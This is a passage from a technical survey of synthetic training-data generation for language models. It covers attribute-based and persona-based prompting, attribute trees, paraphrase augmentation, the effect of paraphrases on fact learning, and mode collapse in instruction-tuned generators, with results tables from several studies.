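3. A filter removes class-dependent values that also fit a neighbouring class. ChatGPT names the five most similar classes and then judges whether each value relates to any of them.
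4. For each sample, the program draws one value per dimension at random and inserts the values into a prompt template.

For "economy", ChatGPT proposed a subtopic about the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers. The filter is meant to remove this subtopic because it fits "international business" equally well, so an article about it would have a doubtful label. With ten subtopics, six continents, five styles and two lengths, each news topic has 600 possible configurations.

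The topic "federal budget" shows how the two kinds of prompt differ. The plain prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a news writer and produce a New York Times article on the federal budget. The attribute-based prompt adds requirements, such as a focus on defence spending, a length of 30–80 words, the style of investigative journalism and a North American setting. All three published samples from the plain prompt open in Washington and report what is in the national budget. The samples from attribute-based prompts describe a German agency that explains budget policy to citizens, the role of Mexico's central bank, and cuts to a Japanese development foundation.

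The same samples have some obvious flaws. Japan has no federal government, so its "federal budget" is an error, caused by pairing a topic with a location at random. The Mexican article begins with the words "Op Eds", which ChatGPT apparently copied from the style requirement. The real articles in this class are also more specific than anything in either generated set. In one, the emergency manager of Detroit asks creditors to accept a small fraction of what they are owed, and in another, the Postal Service asks Congress to let it run its own health plan. A designer could add city bankruptcies to the list of subtopics, but only by thinking of them in advance.

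### What the student gains

Yu and colleagues tested the method on four collections of real text: New York Times articles, Amazon reviews sorted by product type, Reddit posts sorted by community, and StackExchange questions sorted by subject. For each collection, they generated as many samples as the real training set contained (between 9,000 and 27,000) and trained BERT on them. The table gives accuracy on real test data, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap between plain prompts and real training data that the attributes closed.

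| Dataset | Classes | Class-conditional prompts | Attribute-based prompts | Real data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 26 | 75.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 70% |
| Amazon | 23 | 57.3% | 66.1% | 82.2% | 35% |
| Reddit | 45 | 53.5% | 63.3% | 84.2% | 32% |
| StackExchange | 50 | 42.9% | 49.0% | 67.6% | 25% |

The attributes helped in every case, by six to ten points, but only the generated news articles came close to replacing real data. Training on them gave a slightly higher F1 than training on the real articles (82.3 against 81.0). The real news set was a fairly weak baseline, though, because its largest class had 357 times as many articles as its smallest, while the generated sets had classes of equal size.

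Filtering out ambiguous values also contributes to the gain. Without the filter, accuracy was 80.4% on the New York Times, 61.7% on Amazon, 61.2% on Reddit and 45.9% on StackExchange. The filter accounts for about half of the improvement on Amazon and StackExchange. It only removes values, so it cannot add variety, and it presumably helps mainly by keeping labels correct.

This qualifies Yu and colleagues' conclusion that a lack of diversity limits the student's performance more than wrong labels do. They tested three earlier methods that aim to limit the harm from bad samples. On the plain news data, the best of these reached 77.1%. Combined with attribute-based prompts, the same methods reached between 80.9% and 82.1%. The conclusion seems right for plain prompts, which produce samples close to the centre of each class. Wrong labels become a bigger problem once attributes push the samples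 towards the edges.

The strongest evidence for this argument is that, on all four datasets, attribute-based prompts with 5% of the generation budget gave results at least as good as plain prompts with the full budget. The longer prompts cost more per sample (38% more for news), but most of the extra plain samples evidently added very little. Raising the temperature, which makes the generator choose unlikely words more often, did not solve this. The best result for plain prompts on the New York Times rose only from 76.0% to 76.8%.

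Yu and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the range of values or from a few particularly good ones. They held one attribute at a single value, left the others random, and trained on 50 samples per class. Most of these datasets did worse than fully random ones. Combining the best single value of each attribute also did clearly worse than drawing values at random. So the range itself matters, and searching for one ideal prompt would not have given the same benefit.

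A better generator does not necessarily produce better training data when the prompt is plain. Averaged over the datasets, plain prompts to ChatGPT produced worse training data than plain prompts to text-curie-001, an older and less capable model. With attribute-based prompts, ChatGPT's data was no longer worse. This would be expected if ChatGPT follows requirements better but produces less varied text without them.

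Adding attributes to the prompt helps less when the class label gives little information about a text's subject. On three review datasets labeled only as positive or negative, attributes added 0.3, 2.2 and 4.3 points. On AG News, where the labels are four news topics, they added 8.4 points.

### How much more varied the data is

The diversity measurements are less one-sided than the accuracy results. Each cell below gives the values for class-conditional prompts, attribute-based prompts and, in brackets, real data. Lower similarity means more diversity.

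| Dataset | Similarity within a class | Similarity over all pairs | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.568 → 0.474 (0.358) | 0.135 → 0.182 (0.122) | 20,600 → 21,400 (70,800) |
| Amazon | 0.620 → 0.483 (0.251) | 0.241 → 0.246 (0.114) | 11,600 → 14,000 (44,700) |
| Reddit | 0.818 → 0.474 (0.261) | 0.201 → 0.122 (0.054) | 19,900 → 25,400 (50,800) |
| StackExchange | 0.804 → 0.375 (0.196) | 0.302 → 0.114 (0.063) | 13,300 → 17,800 (52,300) |

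Attribute-based prompting is designed to reduce similarity within a class, and it did so on all four datasets. Similarity over all pairs, which mostly reflects how close the classes are to one another, rose on the New York Times dataset and very slightly on Amazon. With plain prompts, generated news articles on different topics were already about as similar on average as real ones (0.101 against 0.098), and adding locations and styles shared across topics raised the figure to 0.159. StackExchange posts generated with plain prompts on different subjects were much more alike, at 0.282, perhaps because they shared stock phrases, and adding attributes reduced the figure to 0.105.

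None of this predicts the size of the student's gain very well. Similarity within a class fell by 0.43 on StackExchange and by only 0.14 on Amazon, yet accuracy rose more on Amazon. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but they show that a large fall in similarity does not guarantee a large improvement.

The generated text still had a much smaller vocabulary than real text, half the size on Reddit and about a third on the other datasets. Length may explain some of the gap, since the prompts asked for at most 150 words. But the vocabulary of the news articles grew by only 4% when the prompts specified subtopics, styles and continents. The attributes changed the articles' content much more than the words ChatGPT used, which fits the second formula, since attributes don't change the generator's habits within each configuration.

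### Personas as ready-made bundles of attributes

A short list of attributes also runs out of new combinations. AttrPrompt had 500 configurations per Reddit community and 400 per StackExchange subject, but needed about 590 and 540 samples respectively, so some configurations had to repeat. Adding dimensions gives more combinations, but it takes more work and produces more absurd pairings.

A persona, meaning a short description of a person, varies many attributes at once without anyone having to list them. If the airline prompts for a baggage question from "a cellist who tours with a youth orchestra", the generator might write "Does my cello need its own seat on the Chicago flight, and can twelve violins go in the cabin?" The subject, the vocabulary and the size of the group all come from one description, so they are more likely to fit together than values drawn separately.

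Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, took this to an extreme with Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas extracted automatically from web text. They argue that a model's knowledge includes a great many perspectives, and that each persona gives access to a different one. They used the personas to generate maths and logic problems, user requests, informative texts and game characters. The public release is much smaller. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares the large persona collections available in August 2026, lists 200,000 personas for it and a million for Nemotron-Personas-USA.

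The best-known result comes from mathematics. According to the summary *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, a 7-billion-parameter student model trained on 1.07 million of these problems scored 64.9% on MATH, a test of competition problems, matching a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The score does not show how much the personas contributed, because a million maths problems generated without personas would probably also have helped a small model.

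*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison for instruction tuning. They selected the more specialised personas from Persona Hub and had GPT-4o write one demanding instruction for each. GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best. Llama-3-8B trained on 30,000 of these examples won 32.8% of length-corrected comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The same model trained on 300,000 examples from Magpie, the method without seeds, won 24.1%.

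They then generated 10,000 examples without personas. The average distance from each instruction to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.497 to 0.023, so almost every instruction had a near-copy somewhere in the set. This directly supports the claim that a generator keeps producing the same few things when the prompt doesn't specify any variation. But the instructions also became much easier, so the fall in the student's score could be due to either change. Two further datasets, in which GPT-4o rewrote the persona-based instructions to be easier while keeping their topics, help to separate the two effects.

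| Training data (10,000 examples) | Difficulty (1–10) | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personas | 3.1 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Personas, rewritten to be easiest | 2.9 | 21.9% | 15.0% |
| Personas, rewritten to be easier | 3.6 | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| Personas, original difficulty | 7.4 | 31.0% | 30.3% |

The first two datasets are about equally difficult. The one with personas leads by eight points on the length-corrected measure, which is nearly half of the total gain, and the most likely reason is its greater variety of topics. It has no lead on the uncorrected measure. Yin and colleagues present difficulty as an important cause of the improvement, and their results support that better than they support a large separate effect of variety.

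The quality of the answers mattered at least as much. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model behind the Magpie data, replaced GPT-4o as the generator, the prompts stayed as difficult but the student's score fell to 14.6%. A Magpie baseline in the same set of experiments scored 15.4%, so personas gave no advantage over Magpie when the generator was the same. The PiKa instructions were also no more varied than Magpie's, which had an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 0.598. Yin and colleagues call the two comparable.

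Personas also performed much like ordinary attributes in a small classification study. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, Inoshita and Harada (2025) used personas with an age, a job, a personality type, a social background and a situation to generate 3,000 tweets expressing six emotions. Rules and a model-based check excluded combinations such as a lawyer in elementary school. A classifier trained on the tweets reached 35.9% accuracy on real ones, compared with 34.8% for AttrPrompt and 56.8% for real training data. A one-point lead on a single small dataset is weak evidence that the extra detail was worth the effort.

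### Attribute trees

Neither approach guarantees that the dataset covers its subject. A handful of attributes may omit something important, and a random set of personas may all lead to questions about the same things. Several recent systems therefore have a model outline the subject first, then generate samples for each part.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TreeSynth*, removed the human choice of attributes entirely. The only input is a description of the data, for instance "questions that customers send to an airline". GPT-4o builds a tree from it:

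1. It writes ten sample questions that are as different as possible.
2. It chooses the one dimension that best separates them, perhaps the stage of the journey, and sorts them into values such as "booking" and "at the airport".
3. It adds values that the ten samples missed, such as "during a connection". Each value becomes a branch.
4. It repeats the process inside each branch until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

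Each branch can split along a different dimension. Questions about booking might divide by payment method, and questions after landing by the item lost, so the generator never has to combine a lost suitcase with a payment method. A tree with four levels and up to ten values at each split can have 10,000 end points. Ten samples for each would give 100,000, the size of the maths and coding datasets in the study. If a dimension has too many values to list, such as the numbers in a maths problem, the program draws one at random as needed.

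The fairest comparison is with 100,000 samples from GPT-4o without a tree. For problems in the style of GSM8K, the school maths test, the tree reduced average similarity from 0.45 to 0.35, and a Llama 3.1 8B student's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. On MATH it rose from 24.3% to 30.3%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a stronger student, gained less, from 83.2% to 86.4% on GSM8K and from 62.8% to 66.8% on MATH. It did not improve on HumanEval, one of the two coding tests. Diversity was again only part of the explanation. GSM8K's own 7,500 training problems were more varied than the samples generated without a tree, but Qwen scored only 68.8% after training on them. The experiments did not include AttrPrompt, so they don't show whether a tree is better than a short list of attributes chosen by a person.

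An automatic tree also conflicts with the argument for attributes, because the generator supplies the range that was supposed to come from outside it. If all ten sample questions came from American travellers, nothing in them would suggest splitting by country. Telling the model to cover every value does not ensure that it can list them all.

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, measured how serious this is. In their system, Simula, a model proposes the main dimensions of a dataset, and a person or another model call accepts or rejects them. The model then expands each dimension into a tree. At every node it proposes subcategories several times, and a separate critic step adds, merges and removes entries. The study compared trees built by Gemini 2.5 Flash with six made by experts. As judged by a model, Simula's trees contained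 on average about three quarters of the experts' categories, while trees written in one attempt contained about half. Simula's figure was 99% for the chemical elements but 46% for classes of animals. For the three subjects without a settled classification, such as types of online harm, Simula also found many sound categories that the experts had not listed.

A model can list far more kinds of thing than it would produce if asked for samples one at a time, although the list still has gaps. This may be why automatically generated attributes help at all. The earlier entries of a list stay in the model's context, which probably also explains why Singh and colleagues got more variety by requesting many samples in one response.

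Simula also tries to prevent mistakes like the Japanese federal budget. Before sampling, the model decides which trees it can sensibly combine, so that a children's story does not get a horror theme. It then turns each combination into several prompts, writing them together so that they differ. For example, "house cat, poem, travel enthusiast" might become a request for a haiku about a cat that goes on an adventure. A critic then checks that each sample meets its requirements.

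Davidson and colleagues tested these parts separately by training Gemma 3 4B on up to 512,000 samples per dataset. The baseline used only the top level of each tree, which is roughly what AttrPrompt does. Deeper trees alone did no better than the baseline on law exam questions, and their GSM8K results improved slightly more slowly than the baseline's as the dataset grew. Without deeper trees, using several prompts per combination and making half of them more complex also gave uneven results. Together, the two changes improved results on every dataset. This suggests that a wide range of topics is not enough if the samples within each topic are alike, though the added complexity may explain some of the gain, as it did in *PiKa*.

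*DeepPersona* applies the same idea to people, with a tree of hundreds of human attributes drawn from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. These conversations bring in some information from outside the generator. *Persona Generators* (2026), which is mainly about testing products on simulated users, describes programs that produce sets of personas chosen to cover both unusual and typical opinions and behaviour.

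Much of the human work has therefore become optional. AttrPrompt needed someone to choose the dimensions and review the values, including up to 260 subtopics for the news topics alone, and Yu and colleagues list this effort among its limitations. With TreeSynth, a person only has to write the description and set the size of the tree. The remaining work is mostly computation. The full version of Simula makes up to five times as many model calls per sample as the baseline. Davidson and colleagues consider this worthwhile because training costs much more than generation and a better dataset can be smaller.

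## The case for rewording text that already exists: paraphrase augmentation

Self-Instruct and attribute-based prompting both require the generator to write new content, which it sometimes gets wrong, as ChatGPT did with the Japanese federal budget. Paraphrase augmentation only requires it to reword existing text. A real customer's question, for example, is already about something customers want to know, and someone has already labeled it correctly. If the generator changes only the wording, the topic, facts and label should all stay right, which makes paraphrasing the safest way to add variety.

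Suppose a class $c$ has $m$ seed examples, and let $z_i$ be the content of seed $i$, apart from its wording. With equally many paraphrases of each seed, the texts follow

$$p_{\text{para}}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(x \mid z_i)$$

The content comes from real data, and the generator supplies only $p(x \mid z_i)$, the different ways of expressing it. This makes the method safer, but the formula also shows that the dataset covers only $m$ contents, however many paraphrases the generator writes.

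### From word swaps to prompts

Early methods needed no language model. *EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) edited training sentences at random in four ways: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms in random places, swapping pairs of words, and deleting words. "Which flights leave Boston on Friday morning?" might become "Which flights depart Boston on Friday morning?" or "Which flights leave Boston Friday?" Changing about one word in ten worked well. On five classification tasks, the edits raised the average accuracy of small neural networks from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training sentences, but only from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full training sets.

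*AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) argues against deleting words, as EDA does, because this loses information and can mislead the student. Its method only inserts punctuation marks at random, and students trained with it did better than students trained with EDA on all five datasets. Added punctuation barely changes the wording, so part of the benefit of such edits probably comes from making exact sentences harder to memorise.

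Back-translation produces paraphrases by having a model translate a sentence into another language and then back, which usually changes the wording a little. The same method works with existing translations. *ParaFusion* (Jayawardena and Yapa, 2024) describes ParaNMT, a collection of more than 50 million English sentence pairs. Its makers took Czech sentences with English translations, had a model translate the Czech into English again, and paired the two English versions. Jayawardena and Yapa found badly formed paraphrases and even non-English sentences in the collection.

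They then gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about 700,000 sentences from older paraphrase collections and asked for five varied paraphrases of each. They compared sentence structures using tree edit distance, the number of changes that turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. On sentences that also appear in ParaNMT, ChatGPT's paraphrases differed from the originals by 9.3 changes on average, compared with 3.1 for ParaNMT's.

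It is less certain whether ChatGPT kept the meaning as well as ParaNMT did. With an OpenAI embedding model, its paraphrases were about as similar to the originals as ParaNMT's (95.0% against 94.8%). With SimCSE, similarity was 74% for ChatGPT and 88% for ParaNMT. Jayawardena and Yapa attribute the low scores to less sophisticated embedding models, but they count SimCSE among the advanced ones, so some of the difference may be a real change in meaning.

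### One round of augmentation

*ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) shows what a typical round involves. Intent classification sorts requests by what the person wants, as the airline's help desk does.

1. Choose seeds for each label. Cegin and colleagues used ten intents from personal finance, such as asking for a balance or for a bank's opening hours, with three seed sentences each.
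2. Request several paraphrases of each seed. Their prompt asked ChatGPT to rephrase the sentence five times, and they collected 13 responses per seed. This gave 1,950 paraphrases, and three rounds gave 5,850.
3. Remove duplicates and malformed outputs. After they had dropped blank lines and exact repeats, 5,170 paraphrases remained.
4. Check the label. One of the researchers compared every paraphrase with its seed, and found that all of them kept the meaning and the intent. A second model often does this job when the dataset is large.
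5. Give each accepted paraphrase the label of its seed, add it to the original data, and train the student on the union.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers

Before 2023, researchers who wanted good paraphrases usually paid people online to write them. Cegin and colleagues repeated one such study, replacing the workers with ChatGPT but keeping the same seeds and similar instructions. ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers' paraphrases, although the workers wrote slightly more sentences. ChatGPT also varied the sentence structure more, with an average tree edit distance of 19.0 against 13.7, but its sentences were longer, which tends to increase that distance.

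To see which paraphrases made better training data, they took seeds from five existing datasets, trained BERT on each set of paraphrases, and tested it on the remaining real sentences. The two training sets were about equal in size. In both studies, some prompts also banned certain words to encourage variety.

| Test data | Crowd workers' paraphrases | ChatGPT's paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS (airline questions) | 79.5% | 87.6% |
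| Facebook | 72.7% | 76.5% |
| CLINC150 | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| Snips | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Liu | 93.8% | 93.6% |

ChatGPT's paraphrases were clearly better on the first three datasets, about as good on the other two, and cost about one six-hundredth as much. Cegin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT may have been trained on these public datasets, which could have helped it. They removed the few paraphrases that exactly matched a test sentence, but this would not remove any broader advantage from having trained on the data.

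The paraphrases had two weaknesses. About one in twenty was oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" for a question about where to find a bank. ChatGPT never replaced a name with an alternative. If a seed contained "NY", so did every paraphrase, whereas the crowd workers also wrote "New York". This would matter for an airline, because customers use city names, airport names and airport codes for the same place.

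Falcon-40B, then a leading open model, did much worse, and only 2,897 of its 5,850 paraphrases passed the same checks. It sometimes answered the seed instead of rewording it. For instance, given a question about a bank's opening hours, it generated a reply asking which bank the customer meant.

### Training a model to paraphrase more freely

Two years later, a model one fortieth of Falcon's size could do the job after some extra training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, started from Llama 3.2 1B and trained it to produce varied paraphrases. Their method, DoAug, has four stages:

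1. The model learns to paraphrase from 100,000 pairs, each with a sentence and a paraphrase by ChatGPT.
2. It then learns to prefer the less obvious paraphrases. For this stage, Wang and colleagues took sentences with five paraphrases each and measured how far the embedding of each paraphrase was from that of the original. They marked the farthest as preferred and the nearest as rejected, which gave 50,000 comparisons.
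3. A first student, trained on the original dataset, helps to estimate which samples matter most for learning. The top third will get paraphrases, the middle third stays as it is, and the bottom third drops out.
4. The model writes five paraphrases of each chosen sample and keeps the one farthest from the original.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on comparisons. For an original sentence $x$, a preferred paraphrase $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises the average of

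$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to a paraphrase, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gave it after the first stage, and $r$ is the ratio of the two. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

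This formula does not directly reward keeping the meaning. The meaning is protected only because both options are paraphrases and the model stays fairly close to one that has learned to paraphrase. In one published example, DoAug rewrote "My joints ache whenever it is cold" as "I have trouble moving my joints in cold weather, causing discomfort", which adds a symptom. Wang and colleagues present this as useful extra detail, and the label may well still be correct. DeepSeek-V3, used as a judge, rated 97% of the paraphrases as similar in meaning and true to their labels.

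Wang and colleagues tested DoAug on twelve English classification datasets, including film reviews, medical abstracts and sentence pairs classified by whether one sentence follows from the other. Each dataset began with 1,200 samples. With DoAug, BERT's average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 73.6%. The average gain relative to each dataset's starting accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for the best of eleven other methods and 5.6% for plain prompted paraphrases from Llama 3.1 8B.

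Preferring distant paraphrases accounts for only part of this lead. Wang and colleagues also trained two other students, GPT-2 and T5-large, on three of the datasets and switched off parts of the method. Averaging those six results gives a rough breakdown:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original samples | 67.0% |
| Selected samples, no paraphrases | 69.1% |
| Selected samples with ordinary paraphrases | 70.8% |
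| Full DoAug, with more distant paraphrases | 71.7% |

Choosing the samples added about two points before the model reworded anything. Ordinary paraphrases added 1.7 points, and more varied ones another 0.9. A comparison between DoAug and a plain paraphrase prompt therefore mixes the effects of rewording and variety with the benefit of discarding less useful samples.

### Why rewording helps a model learn facts

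A classifier learns from paraphrases which differences in wording to ignore. Paraphrases serve a different purpose for a model that must learn facts from its training text, and the clearest evidence comes from an experiment with invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies, then trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but had never seen a question about them.

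They repeated this with different versions of the biographies and otherwise the same training settings:

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences, order shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording and shuffled order | 96.6% |

With only one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but failed to answer most questions about it. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better. The few correct answers were mostly about birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

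To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one version of each biography, the classifier could barely read the employer until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the birth date, university and subject that came before it, and had not linked it to the name, which is the only one of these details a question contains. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, the classifier could read all six details almost perfectly before the first of them appeared. When the surrounding words keep changing, only the name reliably predicts the details, so the model learns to use it.

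Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them. An ordinary prompt that paraphrases one sentence at a time would miss this benefit, and Allen-Zhu and Li recommend also asking the generator to change the order. They add that a small model is good enough, because rewording a fact does not require prior knowledge of it.

Rewording only part of the text may be enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though each still had only one biography. The extra biographies apparently taught the model to associate such facts with names in general. Ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. An alternative to rewording is to mix questions and answers into the pretraining data. When the data included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered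 86.6% of the questions about the other half, despite seeing only one version of each biography.

The models were small and the texts very uniform. On the web, well-known facts already appear in many wordings, so the finding matters most for facts that only a few documents mention. The finding is also one of the main arguments for rephrasing web text before pretraining.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) later obtained mixed results with larger models and more natural data in *HUBBLE*. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly ordinary web text. To study memorisation, they inserted biographies of invented people and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, repeating some of them up to 256 times. In one version, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a new paraphrase for every repetition.

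The models trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions, but models did learn facts from the paraphrased biographies. Given only a name, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right details more often after many paraphrases than after equally many exact copies. Exact copies worked better when the test supplied the rest of the biography (100% against 89% for paraphrases), as expected if they mainly teach the model to continue a familiar text. The smaller model could pick out facts from the paraphrased biographies but could not state them in its own words.

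Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of exam questions is too little to teach the task, so the model only memorises them. The exam may also have been too hard for these models in any wording, since versions not trained on the questions scored 24.9% and 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Another likely reason is that a biography repeats a name the model can attach a fact to, while the answer to an exam question is a letter that means nothing without the exact list of options. Both studies found that paraphrases help with facts about named people, but the exam result is a reason not to assume they will help with every kind of content.

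### When paraphrases run out

The main objection to paraphrase augmentation is that it adds no new content, so its benefits must level off. Paraphrases of a question about Friday flights will not teach the student that customers also ask about refunds. Four similar paraphrases of the flight question had a Vendi score of only about 1.4. If the generator could keep writing equally distinct ones, a hundred would score about 2.2 and a thousand about 2.8, while a hundred unrelated questions would score 100.

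The training results show the same pattern. Wei and Zou found that models trained on only 500 sentences benefited from many edited copies of each, and they recommend 16. With 5,000 sentences or more, making more than four copies of each did not help. Their edits were much cruder than modern paraphrases, so the exact numbers may not apply to paraphrasing. Cegin and colleagues did not test how many paraphrases of one seed are useful, but their finding about "NY" suggests that even paraphrasing misses some wordings.

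But this limit matters only once the student has seen enough different wordings. Every version of the biographies contained the same six facts, yet accuracy rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Adding facts about more people would not have fixed that problem if each fact still appeared in only one wording.

DoAug's results only partly support this reply. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, where BERT already scored 95.75%, paraphrases raised accuracy by 0.05 points. The largest gain was 17 points on MNLI, a sentence-pair task where the student started at 43%. But the student gained less than three points on RTE and ANLI, two similar tasks where it also started close to chance. A low score therefore does not show that the student needs more varied wording. Testing it on fresh paraphrases of its own training sentences is a more direct check. If it already labels those correctly, more paraphrases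 of the same seeds will probably teach it little.

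## Whether prompting alone can supply variety

Self-Instruct and attribute-based prompting depend on the generator for new content, and the generator is now usually an instruction-tuned model. Researchers disagree about how much variety such a model can supply. Some hold that it still has the range it acquired in pretraining and will cover a domain if prompted in the right way. Others hold that instruction tuning narrowed its output, so variety has to come from another source, such as a base model, a mixture of generators or more seed examples.

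### Mode collapse and its causes

Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to return a few typical outputs where many would be acceptable. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. When the prompt asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human answers available. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conformist over successive releases, although the latest Claude generation became less so.

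The best-known explanation comes from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*. Developers usually follow instruction tuning on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) with training on human judgements of which answers are better (preference training). Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers favour familiar text, and that preference training passes this bias on. For a given prompt, they model the reward for a response $y$ as

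$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y) + \varepsilon$$

where $U(y)$ is the response's real usefulness, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability that a base model gives it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A positive $\alpha$ means that typical text earns a higher rating than it deserves. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and checked whether the more probable response also had the higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this may not be bias, because a clearly written answer can be both more predictable and more helpful.

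Preference training raises the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto e^{U(y)/\beta}\; p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which is above 1 whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Among equally good responses the exponential term is constant, so training simply raises the base model's probabilities to the power $\gamma$. Suppose three equally good baggage questions have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\gamma = 3$, these become 88.5%, 11.1% and 0.4%.

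The raters can explain only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage in the training of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before the model had learned from any ratings. Parikh likewise found that supervised fine-tuning moved models towards the common answers more than any other stage in three open training pipelines.

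This loss is not inevitable, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that the chat format also contributes to the loss, as the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's reply considerably narrow what the model writes.

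### Letting a base model write the draft

If training narrows the output, a designer can use the model as it was before that training. In BARE (Base-Refine), a method by Zhu and colleagues, a base model writes each draft after reading three seed examples, and an instruction-tuned model then edits the drafts one at a time. In one example, the base model wrote a problem about taking 45 pupils on a trip in buses that hold 23. Its answer was to hire one bus and put the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The editing model added that the school had no van and corrected the answer to two buses.

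Editing preserved the variety of the base model's maths problems: their average similarity was 0.313 before editing and 0.305 after. Zhu and colleagues also tried several prompts meant to make GPT-4o's output more varied. The last column gives the accuracy of a small Llama student model trained on 1,000 of the maths problems.

| Source of the samples | Similarity, emails | Similarity, maths | Student on GSM8K |
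|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one at a time | 0.574 | 0.427 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, with personas | 0.580 | 0.308 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, asked to differ from earlier samples | 0.511 | 0.398 | 17% |
| GPT-4o, many in one response | 0.363 | 0.347 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, new seed examples in each prompt | 0.511 | 0.463 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 0.350 | 0.313 | 22% |
| BARE: Llama 3.1 8B base, edited by GPT-4o | 0.379 | 0.295 | 33% |

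Prompting with personas matched the base model's diversity on mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to surface detail. A sum about a baker's loaves and the same sum about an astronaut's rations have rather different embeddings, but a model would learn the same arithmetic from both. Personas made no difference on emails.

The table makes prompting look weaker than it probably is, because only BARE had a second pass to correct mistakes. A separate test, in which an instruction-tuned model also wrote the drafts, shows how much that pass matters:

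| Draft by Llama 3.1 70B | Edited by | Similarity | Student on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Nobody | 0.421 | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | Itself | 0.422 | 25.4% |
| Base | Instruction-tuned version | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base | GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

Without any extra training, the student scored 21.8%. Editing by GPT-4o added 8.4 points to the score from instruction-tuned drafts without making the drafts more varied, and switching to base drafts added another 5.0. With 500 test questions, each score is uncertain by about four points, so neither of the two gains from base drafts is reliable on its own, though both are in the same direction. The first row gives 22.4% for unedited instruction-tuned output, but the paper's main results give 17.8% for the same setup. Unedited base output is clearly better than the lower figure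 but level with the higher one.

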